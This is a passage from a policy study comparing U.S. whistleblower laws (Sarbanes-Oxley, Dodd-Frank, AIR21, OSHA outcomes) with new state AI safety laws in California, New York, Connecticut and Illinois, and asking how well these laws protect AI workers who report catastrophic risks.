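AIR21, the aviation whistleblower law, depends heavily on aviation regulation. OSHA describes it as protecting reports of actual or alleged violations of federal aviation safety rules, while the railroad law also expressly covers reports of "a hazardous safety or security condition". The San Francisco Public Press found that these laws protect reports of hazards that break no rule, but that finding fits railroads better than aviation. An AI law that copied AIR21 would protect few reports until AI had safety rules as detailed as aviation's.

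### Sarbanes-Oxley's first years

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers one subject, corporate fraud, in nearly every industry. It was a response to the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which employees had helped to expose. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project called the act "the promised land."

Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations*, a 2007 study of how the Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower law worked, recounts that senators weakened the law before it passed. An early draft let employees go straight to federal court. A compromise with a group of Republican senators made employees wait 180 days while the Labor Department considered the case, and shortened the deadline for filing a complaint from 180 days to 90.

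The next dispute began when the administration read the law as not covering some reports to individual members of Congress. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who had written the whistleblower provision, objected in a series of letters. In a 2003 speech in the Congressional Record, Leahy said the Labor Department had given in on January 24, almost half a year after the first letter.

OSHA investigates Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, and either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge in the Labor Department. Moberly, a law professor, collected every OSHA decision on complaints filed between August 2002 and July 2005 and every decision by the judges up to June 2006, more than 700 in all. Using every decision avoids a problem with studies of court cases, which often use only published opinions that may be unrepresentative.

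OSHA ruled for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it decided, or 3.6%. Judges did so in 6 of 93, or 6.5%. The most common reasons for ruling against employees were these:

| Reason | Share of employee losses at OSHA | Share of employee losses before judges |
|---|---|---|
| The employee filed too late | 18.8% | 33.8% |
| The law did not cover the employer | 15.4% | 28.9% |
| The law did not protect the report | 18.2% | 24.1% |
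| The report did not contribute to the employer's action | 35.5% | 21.7% |

Some decisions gave more than one reason. Judges applied the deadline strictly. In one case, an employee had agreed not to file during settlement talks, and the company had agreed not to object if the complaint was late. The judge still dismissed the complaint as late.

Judges ruled in only nine cases on whether the whistleblowing had led to the employer's action, and employees won five. When OSHA considered the same question, employees won only 10.7% of the time. Moberly concludes that OSHA misapplied a burden of proof that Congress had designed to help employees.

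### What the 1,000 dismissals do and do not show

In October 2010, Leahy and Grassley wrote to the Secretary of Labor that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of about 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases. Their letter, reprinted by River Cities' Reader (2010), says that "many" of these employees lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. The press release introducing the letter wrongly suggests that all the dismissals were for this reason.

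Few early claims failed because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Moberly's percentages imply that judges excluded about 10 employees for this reason, out of 83 losses with an identifiable reason. For OSHA it was about 5 out of 324. The rule may have mattered more later, and it may have discouraged some employees from filing. But late filing defeated many more of the early claims, and a general law can set a short deadline just as easily as a sector-specific one.

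Employers' lawyers said most of the claims were weak. The Center for Public Integrity (2010), a nonprofit news organization, describes one of their examples, in which an employee used Sarbanes-Oxley to challenge being fired over a complaint about ventilation. The judge ruled that the complaint had nothing to do with fraud.

Some of the claims OSHA rejected were strong. Amy Stroupe, a fraud investigator at the bank BB&T, uncovered a large real estate Ponzi scheme that had borrowed $20 million from the bank, and BB&T fired her. OSHA found no retaliation. On appeal, a judge found that the bank had retaliated and called it "virtually unfathomable" that BB&T would fire such a valued employee over minor issues. Stroupe and the bank then settled.

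By June 2010, OSHA had upheld 25 claims, dismissed 1,066 and overseen 230 settlements. Employees had won about 2% of the cases OSHA decided. If settlements count as successes, as OSHA thought they should, the rate rises to 19%. Employees' lawyers objected that a settlement might provide only a letter of recommendation or a small payment to avoid further legal costs.

Poor investigations hurt whistleblowers in many industries. In 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general found that the vast majority of whistleblower investigations missed basic steps such as interviewing witnesses (The Washington Times, 2010). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, said OSHA had done little to ensure its investigators had the training and equipment they needed (Center for Public Integrity).

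OSHA, whose main job is workplace safety, was also unfamiliar with fraud. Moberly cites a report that it had to give its investigators books on securities law. Complaints could instead go to a specialist agency such as the SEC, but Moberly notes that the SEC had shown little interest in retaliation cases. Drafters of an AI statute would face the same kind of choice, between an agency that knows retaliation and one that knows the technology.

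### How Congress and the courts widened the law

In July 2010 Congress amended Sarbanes-Oxley through the Dodd-Frank Act, a much larger financial reform. The amendment covered credit rating agencies and any subsidiary whose finances appear in a public company's consolidated statements. It also restored the 180-day deadline. A chart from the Iowa Division of Labor (2022) shows that this change was abrupt, with the 90-day limit applying to complaints filed by July 20.

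Results at OSHA did not improve immediately. From October 2010 to late May 2011, the agency upheld no Sarbanes-Oxley claims, dismissed 81 and oversaw 22 settlements, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). Many of those complaints probably concerned events before the amendment. In May 2011, the Labor Department's review board also relaxed the test for a protected report in Sylvester v. Parexel International, no longer requiring employees to show that their reports "definitively and specifically" concerned one of the listed kinds of fraud.

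The amendment did not settle whether the law covered a public company's private contractors. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that advised and managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were subject to the law but, like most mutual funds, had no employees. If the law protected only a public company's own staff, it would have protected nobody who reported fraud at the funds.

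In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects whistleblowers who work for a public company's contractors. The dissenting justices warned that this could let a babysitter sue under a securities law because her employer works for a public company. The majority thought such cases unlikely and said the two plaintiffs did the kind of work Congress had in mind. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) compare the plaintiffs' position to that of outside evaluators who test AI models. The comparison is imperfect because some evaluators work with a developer without a paid contract.

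Ten years later the Court took up the burden of proof. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant the reports, and UBS fired him in 2012. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

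In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower does not have to prove retaliatory intent. As under California's section 1102.6, the whistleblower only has to show that the report contributed to the firing, and the employer can still win by proving it would have fired the employee anyway. In 2025, thirteen years after UBS fired Murray, the appeals court ordered a new trial in his case because of another problem with the jury instructions.

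### Dodd-Frank and employees who tell only their boss

The Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, created a whistleblower program at the SEC. People whose information leads to a large enough penalty can receive 10% to 30% of it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the program recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 tips and gave awards to 47 people. These rewards depend on a penalty, so they would not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

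Dodd-Frank also gave whistleblowers a stronger claim for retaliation. An employee can sue in federal court without going to the Labor Department, usually has six years to do so, and can recover double back pay. The SEC interpreted this protection to cover employees who had reported only inside their companies.

Paul Somers, a vice president at the data center company Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him. He had not told the SEC, and he missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission."

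Suppose an accountant at a public company reports a fraud only to a supervisor and is fired. She can use Sarbanes-Oxley if she complains to the Labor Department 170 days later, but not if she waits 190 days. She has no claim under Dodd-Frank because she didn't also write to the SEC before she was fired. If she had, she would still have years to sue.

The ruling gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before their employer can fix the problem, which many companies would rather avoid. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2019 to protect employees who report internally, but it did not become law. The gap came from a definition of "whistleblower" that a general law could also contain. The confusion arose because two overlapping statutes treated the same report differently.

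### Deadlines, burdens of proof and results

The laws that OSHA enforces also differ in how closely a worker must connect the report to the punishment. Under a but-for test, the worker must show that the employer would not have acted without the report. Under a motivating-factor test, the report must have been one of the employer's reasons. The contributing-factor test is the easiest for workers to meet, because the report need only have played some part in the decision.

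The table compares three of the laws discussed above with two others. The rules come from OSHA's chart, and the results combine OSHA's published case outcomes for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. The remaining workers withdrew their complaints or took them to federal court.

| Law | Days to file | Test | Can the worker move the case to federal court? | Cases closed | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
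| Nuclear (section 211) | 180 | Contributing factor | After 365 days | 159 | 1% | 27% | 57% |
| Aviation (AIR21) | 90 | Contributing factor | No | 484 | 3% | 17% | 68% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 180 | Contributing factor | After 180 days | 803 | 1% | 19% | 58% |
| Clean Air Act and five other environmental laws | 30 | Motivating factor | No | 278 | 4% | 21% | 62% |
| Workplace safety (section 11(c)) | 30 | But-for | No | 12,957 | 1% | 27% | 54% |

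Workers still have only 30 days to file a complaint under the Clean Air Act, a deadline that ACUS criticized in 1987. Updating each law separately has allowed some to fall far behind the others.

Section 11(c), the workplace safety law that covers most industries, has the least favorable rules in the table. Yet workers settled or won about 27% of their cases under it, compared with 21% under Sarbanes-Oxley and 28% under the nuclear law. These rates don't show that section 11(c) is a good law, because employers may find it cheaper to settle with an injured warehouse worker than with a senior accountant. Some of the strongest Sarbanes-Oxley cases may also leave OSHA for federal court, a route that employees took in 11% of cases. But there is no sign in these figures that sector-specific laws produce better results at OSHA.

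The wider coverage of Sarbanes-Oxley also did not raise the share of claims that OSHA upheld. In these six years it upheld 9 claims and dismissed 466, a success rate of about 2%, compared with 3.6% in Moberly's study. More people could bring a claim after 2010, an improvement that a success rate can't measure. Settlements may also have become more common, making up 19% of outcomes, compared with 12% in the early years.

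Even separate whistleblower laws can share a burden-of-proof test. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office (2015), a group of senators wrote that Congress had chosen the two-step test to address retaliation in various industries and to "facilitate relief." When the Labor Department's review board reconsidered the test in a railroad case, Senator Ron Wyden's office (2016) warned that merging the two steps would make it harder for whistleblowers to prove their cases. The board kept both steps. Because so many statutes use similar wording, a ruling in one industry can help or hurt workers in many others.

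In fiscal year 2023, OSHA upheld 23 claims, recorded 868 settlements and dismissed 2,154 claims across all the whistleblower laws it enforced. These appear to be the latest results it has published, as its *Data and Statistics* page still showed figures for 2023 in May 2026.

The proposed federal budget for fiscal year 2027 would leave OSHA with 76 whistleblower staff to handle workplace safety complaints, about two-thirds of the current number, according to JD Supra, a website that publishes articles by law firms. It would reassign the other investigators. Giving OSHA another statute to enforce would do little for AI workers if nobody had time to investigate their complaints.

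### What the studies can say about the choice

Moberly also compared OSHA's decisions under three laws for fiscal years 2003 to 2005. Employees won 2.9% of nuclear cases, 3.6% of Sarbanes-Oxley cases and 9.8% of aviation cases. Congress based Sarbanes-Oxley's protections on AIR21, the aviation law, and OSHA applied both, so the gap between their win rates probably has more to do with the cases than with the statutes' wording. Detailed safety rules might make an aviation complaint easier to prove than a fraud complaint, although nuclear power also has detailed rules and its workers had the lowest success rate. The numbers are also small, with only four nuclear wins and 19 in aviation.

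Workers who took discrimination complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws covering most industries, won 5% to 14% of decided cases, depending on the type of claim. This is weak evidence for general whistleblower laws, because discrimination is a different subject and a different agency decided the cases. Moberly warns that the figures may not be statistically comparable.

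Moberly sees a possible case for a broader law, because narrow boundaries give judges more reasons to reject a claim. He points to California and New Jersey, whose general laws protect reports of any illegal activity, but leaves open whether the benefits of broader protection would exceed the cost to employers. He also acknowledges that Congress may have meant Sarbanes-Oxley to be narrow. The study examines why people lost under one statute, so it can't show how they would have done under another.

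Rewards may matter as much as protection. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, more than the SEC did. They revealed 41% in health care and 14% in industries where employees had little prospect of a reward. Health companies do much of their business with the government, and the False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government share the money it recovers. That act covers every industry, so a legislature can offer rewards without passing a separate law for each one. But the study concerned fraud, and employees who report dangers that break no law may have different motives.

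Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from public lists of well-known ones, and recorded 58 facts about each case. The cases covered 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases, and whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43% to 57%. The figures are ranges because the facts of some cases were unclear.

Half of the whistleblowers reported the problem inside their organization first, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. A law that protects only one kind of report, as Dodd-Frank does, would therefore leave many of them unprotected at some stage. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and money played a part in 27% of cases, though few of them could have received a reward.

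The sample averages two cases per industry, too few to show whether retaliation is worse in some industries than in others. It also leaves out people who stayed silent and those whose warnings had no effect, and famous cases may involve unusually severe retaliation. Beri and Baker recommend a whistleblower office for AI but did not compare it with a general one.

No published study appears to compare similar workers under a sector-specific law and a general one. Recent changes in the law would let researchers compare aircraft manufacturers before and after the 2020 extension of AIR21, or AI workers in California with those in New York. Counting retaliation complaints would not be enough, because a fall in complaints could mean that employers had stopped retaliating or that workers had stopped speaking up. Surveys of workers and records of the dangers they reported would help researchers tell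 which had happened.

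## Would a special rule for AI set a precedent?

Legislators often borrow from earlier whistleblower laws, as Congress did when it protected nuclear workers and when it wrote Sarbanes-Oxley, so SB 53 could influence laws well beyond California. People who call it a precedent may mean that other states will copy it, that its protections will spread to other industries, that its threshold of more than 50 casualties will come to seem normal, or that judges will use it to interpret other laws. Other states had copied it by December 2026, but the other three effects were mostly predictions.

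### What New York copied and what it left out

New York's RAISE Act began with whistleblower protections, six months before SB 53 became law. The March version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) protected employees who told the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of "critical harm." The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The protection applied "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law." The bill counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

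The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 without this section, as the New York State Senate's later text shows. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct," according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the deletion to amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, but the section was gone months before she acted on the bill.

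Bores was largely right. Section 740, the state's general law, covers dangers far smaller than 100 casualties, protects individual contractors and offers fuller remedies than the deleted section did. But AI workers lost the original bill's option of going straight to the attorney general, because section 740 normally requires them to tell a supervisor first. The original bill also stated when a criminal's misuse of a model would count as a harm caused by the developer, a question that section 740 leaves open.

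New York had another chance to adopt special protections that December. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its entire text with California's law, then negotiated a compromise with Bores (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)). The result, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 closely, down to the passage on how AI could improve "wildfire forecasting and prevention." However, it omits California's whistleblower chapter and a legislative finding that whistleblower protections are a key means of increasing transparency.

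The compromise changed what workers can report as a violation. The final version dropped the June version's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a change that Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported while negotiations continued. A worker who objects to a dangerous release will therefore usually have to rely on section 740's danger standard. When the act takes effect in January 2027, workers will also be able to report companies that break its transparency rules.

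Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* argued that duplicating SB 53 would be largely redundant because large developers already had to obey it in California. This argument is stronger for published safety frameworks than for whistleblower protections. Anyone can read a framework published in California, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that California's Labor Code protects only employees whose contracts come under California law. A researcher in an AI company's New York office may have to rely on New York's protections.

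### Connecticut and Illinois

Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed an AI law on May 27, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the law forbids frontier developers to penalize anyone who counts as a whistleblower under existing Connecticut law. It gives the same protection to employees responsible for handling catastrophic risks who have reasonable cause to believe that such a risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) repeats much of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the exception for information publicly available elsewhere. Hunton notes that large developers must also set up internal reporting systems.

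Illinois copied California's whistleblower chapter more closely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, which takes effect in January 2027, defines a covered employee in almost the same words. It has the same reasonable-cause standard, the same requirement to tell employees about their rights and the same anonymous channel at large developers. It also lets employees report to the state's emergency management agency.

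But Illinois left out the provisions that help a California employee win in court. The Illinois General Assembly's text has no special burden of proof, no attorney's fees for successful employees and no rules on injunctions. It also rules out a private right of action, so an employee cannot sue under the act. Its list of conduct that can lead to a civil penalty does not include retaliation.

According to American Legal Blogger, only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's new AI law, except for claims under the state's general Whistleblower Act. An employee fired for reporting a danger will therefore have to use that act. The new law also amends the Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports that a company has violated the AI rules, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

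The general law is usually better for the worker because it is broader and requires only a good-faith belief. The AI law adds the anonymous channel, the notices and a ban on contracts that stop covered employees from reporting. That ban could help an employee whom the company sues for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

| State | Does its AI law protect whistleblowers? | Who may report a lawful catastrophic danger under the AI law? | Main difference from California |
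|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Covered employees | |
| New York | No | Nobody; workers rely on general law | The legislature deleted the protections |
| Connecticut | Yes | Employees responsible for catastrophic risks | The same provision protects whistleblowers as existing state law defines them |
| Illinois | Yes | Covered employees | Employees must use general law to sue |

The main reason politicians and business groups gave for copying California was to make AI rules the same in every state. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, a technology industry group, said that matching California would "help create a de facto national standard," Fox News reported. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to Capitol News Illinois. Copying SB 53 makes the rules more consistent for an AI company with offices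 in several states, but it doesn't make AI workers' protections more consistent with those of workers in other industries.

### Would the protection spread to other workers?

Supporters of broader protection could treat SB 53 as a trial. If it produces useful warnings and few frivolous ones, a California legislator could propose adding a danger standard to the general law, section 1102.5. The first official evidence will be the attorney general's summary of reports, due in January 2027. It may not be very informative about how the standard would work in other industries, because safety staff at a few AI companies do different jobs and face different risks than most of the state's workers.

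No state appears to have extended a danger standard from AI to other industries. New York and Illinois already applied the standard to workers in general when they passed their AI laws. Bores dropped the special protections from New York's AI bill because of the state's general law.

New York legislators have proposed further changes to the general law. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the RAISE Act, is among the sponsors of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law*, which would rewrite section 740. His sponsorship of both bills does not show that one inspired the other. A similar Assembly bill was in the labor committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50.

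Other industries might instead seek whistleblower laws of their own. Federal law developed that way for decades, starting long before SB 53, and would probably have continued to do so without it. The clearest signs of new special rules are within AI itself. A bill before the New York State Senate would regulate AI systems that affect people's civil rights and has a separate whistleblower section. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." It mentioned no other industry in those findings.

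A special law could also make general reform less likely. AI workers have attracted attention that a biologist with the same complaint would struggle to get, and once they have their own protection, they have less reason to campaign for everyone else's. It is too early to know whether this is happening in California.

### Could 50 casualties become normal?

Anchoring is the tendency to judge later numbers against the first one. If legislators start from SB 53's threshold, a proposal to protect workers who warn of ten deaths may look radical, even though New York's general law sets no minimum number of deaths.

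The number has already influenced other states. New York's final act lowered its threshold from "one hundred or more" casualties to "more than fifty," though that threshold affects what companies must assess and publish, not which workers the general law protects. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) gave a contribution to 50 or more deaths as an example of what employees could report under an April version of the bill.

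High harm thresholds in AI whistleblower laws do the most harm in states with weak general whistleblower laws. Suppose a safety researcher warns the state attorney general that a model whose release breaks no law could help someone kill 30 people with a nerve agent. The predicted harm is below SB 53's threshold, but the general laws of New York and Illinois could still protect the researcher, whatever the threshold in those states' AI laws. If a state copied SB 53 but had no general law protecting warnings about danger, the researcher would have no protection under either kind of law.

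California's definition of a covered employee may be more influential than the number. An earlier Illinois bill used nearly the same wording as the original RAISE Act and counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on the risk of critical harm. Illinois instead enacted California's narrower definition, which legislators had added to SB 53 only days before its final votes.

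That looks like anchoring, but lobbying could also explain it. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the people who lobbied to weaken SB 53 then turned to New York and set up a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. If the same companies press for the same limits in every state, the laws may end up alike even if no legislature uses California's as a model.

Later drafters can also improve on the wording of earlier laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act released in Congress that year largely follows the states' definition of catastrophic risk but drops the requirement that the casualties come from a single incident.

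### How judges might use SB 53

If two statutes conflict, courts usually apply the more specific one, on the theory that the legislature considered that situation more closely. California has written this rule into its Code of Civil Procedure. Courts also sometimes infer that when a legislature lists some things, it meant to exclude others, much as a sign that says "guide dogs welcome" suggests that other dogs should stay outside. Both rules help courts work out what the legislature intended, so clear wording in the statute can override them.

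Suppose a recruiter at a large frontier developer tells the attorney general that the company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects covered employees who report such violations, but the recruiter is not a covered employee. The company could argue that the legislature had decided which employees may report violations of SB 53, and that the recruiter therefore can't rely on the general law instead.

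SB 53's savings clause defeats that argument. Section 1107.1(j) of the Labor Code states that the section "does not impair or limit the applicability of Section 1102.5." The clause expressly preserves the right of employees outside SB 53's definition of "covered employee" to report violations of SB 53. Since the two laws don't conflict, a judge has no reason to choose between them.

The clause also makes SB 53's remedies cumulative. Section 5 of the act separately provides that the duties it imposes "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law" and requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

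These provisions preserve workers' existing rights, but a company could still cite SB 53 as evidence that a right never existed. This could matter in at least three situations.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to enter into a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, that prevents a *covered employee* from making a report that section 1102.5 protects. A company might infer that it may use such a contract to silence an employee who is not covered, such as an accountant. The accountant could reply that section 1102.5 already forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent reports, and that a standard contract is effectively a policy. The savings clause keeps that protection in force but does not settle whether it applies to contracts. The accountant has the better argument, since it would be odd if a law meant to increase transparency allowed companies to silence most of their staff.

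The question of precedent also arises in public-policy claims. An engineer who works on transcription software might bring one after being fired for reporting a lawful but catastrophic danger in another product. The company would argue that the legislature had considered whom to protect for such reports and had left this engineer out. The engineer would answer that SB 53 shows that California wants to hear about catastrophic risks, whoever reports them. The savings clause allows the engineer to bring the claim, but its success was uncertain before SB 53 and still is.

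Employers in other industries could also use a special rule for AI against whistleblowers. A biologist who reported a serious danger only loosely connected to any violation of law might ask a court to read section 1102.5 broadly enough to cover the report. The employer could now cite SB 53 as proof that the legislature protects reports of danger explicitly when it wants to. This argument would probably make little difference, because section 1102.5 already refers clearly to violations of law.

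In Illinois, workers would have more to lose if judges let the specific statute displace the general one, because the general law already protects reports of danger. A company might argue, for example, that a covered employee needs reasonable cause and not just good faith. But the Illinois act has a savings clause, much like California's, under which its whistleblower section does not limit the general Whistleblower Act. That clause should defeat the argument.

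New York has no special whistleblower section for AI workers that could conflict with its general law. A company could still claim that the legislature rejected protection for these workers when it deleted such a section from the RAISE Act. Bores's explanation suggests that legislators thought the workers already had protection, although courts may give little weight to one sponsor's account. The final act's clause preserving existing rights and remedies gives workers a stronger argument.

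As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments. The nearest precedent is the Supreme Court's ruling in Vera English's case against General Electric. It favors workers, but it concerned a conflict between federal and state law, not between two laws of the same state.

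## Can general law be adapted to cover AI risks?

If a legislature amends its general whistleblower law instead of writing a separate one for AI, courts don't have to decide how the two fit together. Four changes would matter most to AI workers. The legislature could protect workers who report dangers that break no law, as well as those who report violations. It could give AI companies more safety duties, so that workers have more violations to report. It could also cover contractors and set up a confidential reporting channel run by people who understand AI. The European Union has made all of these changes except the first.

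### How California's experts framed the choice

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom consulted a group of experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report endorses no bill. It starts from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act and considers separately who should have protection, which subjects should qualify and how a worker must report.

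They wrote that covering contractors could make companies more accountable but would also cost more, because developers might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. They observed that most existing laws focus on violations and said that policymakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports. They thought a clear reporting process could also help protect trade secrets. They deliberately left out enforcement and nondisclosure agreements, though they called both essential to designing a whistleblower policy.

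In April 2025, Bullock and Arnold sent the group comments on its draft. The draft seemed to suggest protecting reports of lawful but risky conduct only when the conduct violated the company's own policies. They objected that this rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, because each added commitment would give employees more to report.

The final version still mentions company policies, but only in describing conduct that may be risky without being illegal. It did not adopt the danger standard that Bullock and Arnold suggested. Its section on whistleblowers also does not mention section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which they had called critical context.

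### A danger standard for every worker

Bullock and Arnold suggest wording that would protect a person who "reasonably believes" that a disclosure relates to a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." If California added that wording to section 1102.5, it would probably protect the safety researcher who told the attorney general that a model could help make a biological weapon.

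Adapting general law would also help people whom SB 53 leaves out, though contractors would still have no protection. The engineer working on transcription software could report the same test results. A researcher could warn about 40 injuries, or about a criminal using a model to attack hospitals. The biologist whose laboratory planned to sell dangerous instructions would have the same rights as the AI researcher.

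The main difficulty is the word "specific." Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the nature and timing of AI risks may be very hard to determine in advance and that experts disagree about them, so a worker might struggle to prove a specific danger. Federal judges have interpreted the same phrase in cases about government employees. In Chambers v. Department of the Interior (2008), an appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The researcher's warning is strong on seriousness, but the company would dispute the likelihood by arguing that an attack depends on the decisions of a criminal nobody has identified.

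Other wordings would reduce this problem. Bullock and Arnold quote several from existing laws and bills, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal written for AI.

| What the worker must believe or report | Where the wording comes from | Result for the fired researcher |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably protected, though the company can call the danger speculative |
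| A good-faith report of a hazardous safety or security condition | Federal railroad law | Protected if a model's abilities count as a "condition" |
| Reasonable cause to believe that an activity poses a substantial risk to public safety or security | Colorado's failed AI bill | Protected, with no need to show that the risk is "specific" |
| A reasonable belief that the disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely | Proposal cited by Hastings-Woodhouse | Protected, but a warning about a smaller danger might not be |

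California could also keep the familiar phrase and add a sentence to explain it. The sentence might say that a danger can be specific even if the harm depends on someone misusing a product, and even if nobody can predict when or where it will happen. The researcher would then have to identify the model, its capabilities and the evidence for them, but not the attacker. The biologist could rely on the sentence too, because it would not be limited to AI.

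This change would require no new paperwork from employers, but every employer in California could face claims from workers who had reported dangers that broke no law, and might have to justify dismissing them with clear and convincing evidence. Employers in New York and Illinois already operate under laws that cover reports of danger.

### More duties for AI companies

A legislature can also give workers more violations to report, as SB 53 did, without changing the general whistleblower law. In New York, the RAISE Act will require AI developers to tell the state about incidents of critical harm within 72 hours of discovering them, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). An employee who sees a company miss that deadline will be able to report it under section 740.

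When a worker reports a violation, the government can also enforce the law. California's attorney general, for example, can sue a company that has broken a safety rule, but may have no clear power to act on a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

But this approach misses any danger that the duties don't cover. Suppose a company's framework promises to test whether its model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and the company runs every test and publishes the results on time. An employee discovers that the model gives confident but dangerous advice about drug doses. People could die, but the company has followed its framework. Unless some other law applies, a violation-of-law standard wouldn't protect the employee for reporting the danger.

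Reporting deadlines create another gap. If a company discovers an incident on Monday and has 72 hours to report it, it doesn't miss the deadline until Thursday. An employee who learns on Tuesday that managers plan to hide the incident may have no violation to report yet, although a warning would be most useful then. New York's danger standard could protect the employee in the meantime. A state that copied the deadline but protected only reports of violations would offer less protection.

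Bullock and Arnold's objection to relying on company policies also applies here, because SB 53 leaves much of a safety framework's content to the developer. If a company promises only to test "as appropriate" instead of naming particular tests, its employees have little they can check. Legislators can reduce this problem by writing the most important tests into the law.

They could also forbid companies to release any model that poses an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Most serious dangers would then be violations, so general law would protect nearly the same reports as a danger standard would. But such a ban, which New York dropped from the RAISE Act, restricts what companies may sell, so they have more reason to fight it than to fight whistleblower protection.

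### Contractors and outside evaluators

Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code already bars federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients from retaliating against employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, gross waste, or a violation of law related to a federal contract. Congress created this protection as a four-year pilot program in 2013 and made it permanent in 2016.

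The employee may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), a law enforcement agency or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the inspector general. The employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury if the agency denies relief or, normally, if it has issued no order after 210 days. The employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. No employment agreement can waive these rights.

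The law might even help the fired researcher now, if the AI company has a federal contract. Reports of mismanagement and violations must concern a federal contract or grant, but the law's wording does not require this for reports of danger. The company would reply that complaints go to the inspector general of the agency "involved," which suggests that the danger must relate to that agency's contract. The researcher would also have to show that a state attorney general's office counts as a law enforcement agency. The researcher has a plausible argument on both points, but an employee could not be sure of winning either.

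The law also gives no right to disclose classified information, and it does not cover reports about intelligence agencies' activities by people who work for those agencies' contractors.

A state could use section 4712 as a model for protecting people who test AI models at outside firms. One particularly useful provision generally makes retaliation illegal even if a government official asked the contractor for it. Under a similar rule for private clients, a testing firm that fired an evaluator for reporting a danger could not defend itself by saying that the AI developer had insisted on it.

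The model still leaves some evaluators unprotected. A freelance red-teamer has no employer to sue, though a law could cover individual contractors, as New York's general law does. A developer could also stop working with a testing firm, and section 4712 gives rights only to the worker, not the firm.

Most of the cost that Bommasani and colleagues identified comes from building reporting channels for outsiders. A legislature could forbid retaliation against contractors without requiring companies to build those channels.

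### A confidential channel for AI reports

Bullock and Arnold suggest that handling reports well may matter even more than forbidding retaliation. They expect that without a designated office, there would be no clear chain of command for assessing a warning about AI, sharing it securely or acting on it. They recommend a secure government hotline or office with set procedures. Companies would benefit too, because officials would be less likely to leak trade secrets.

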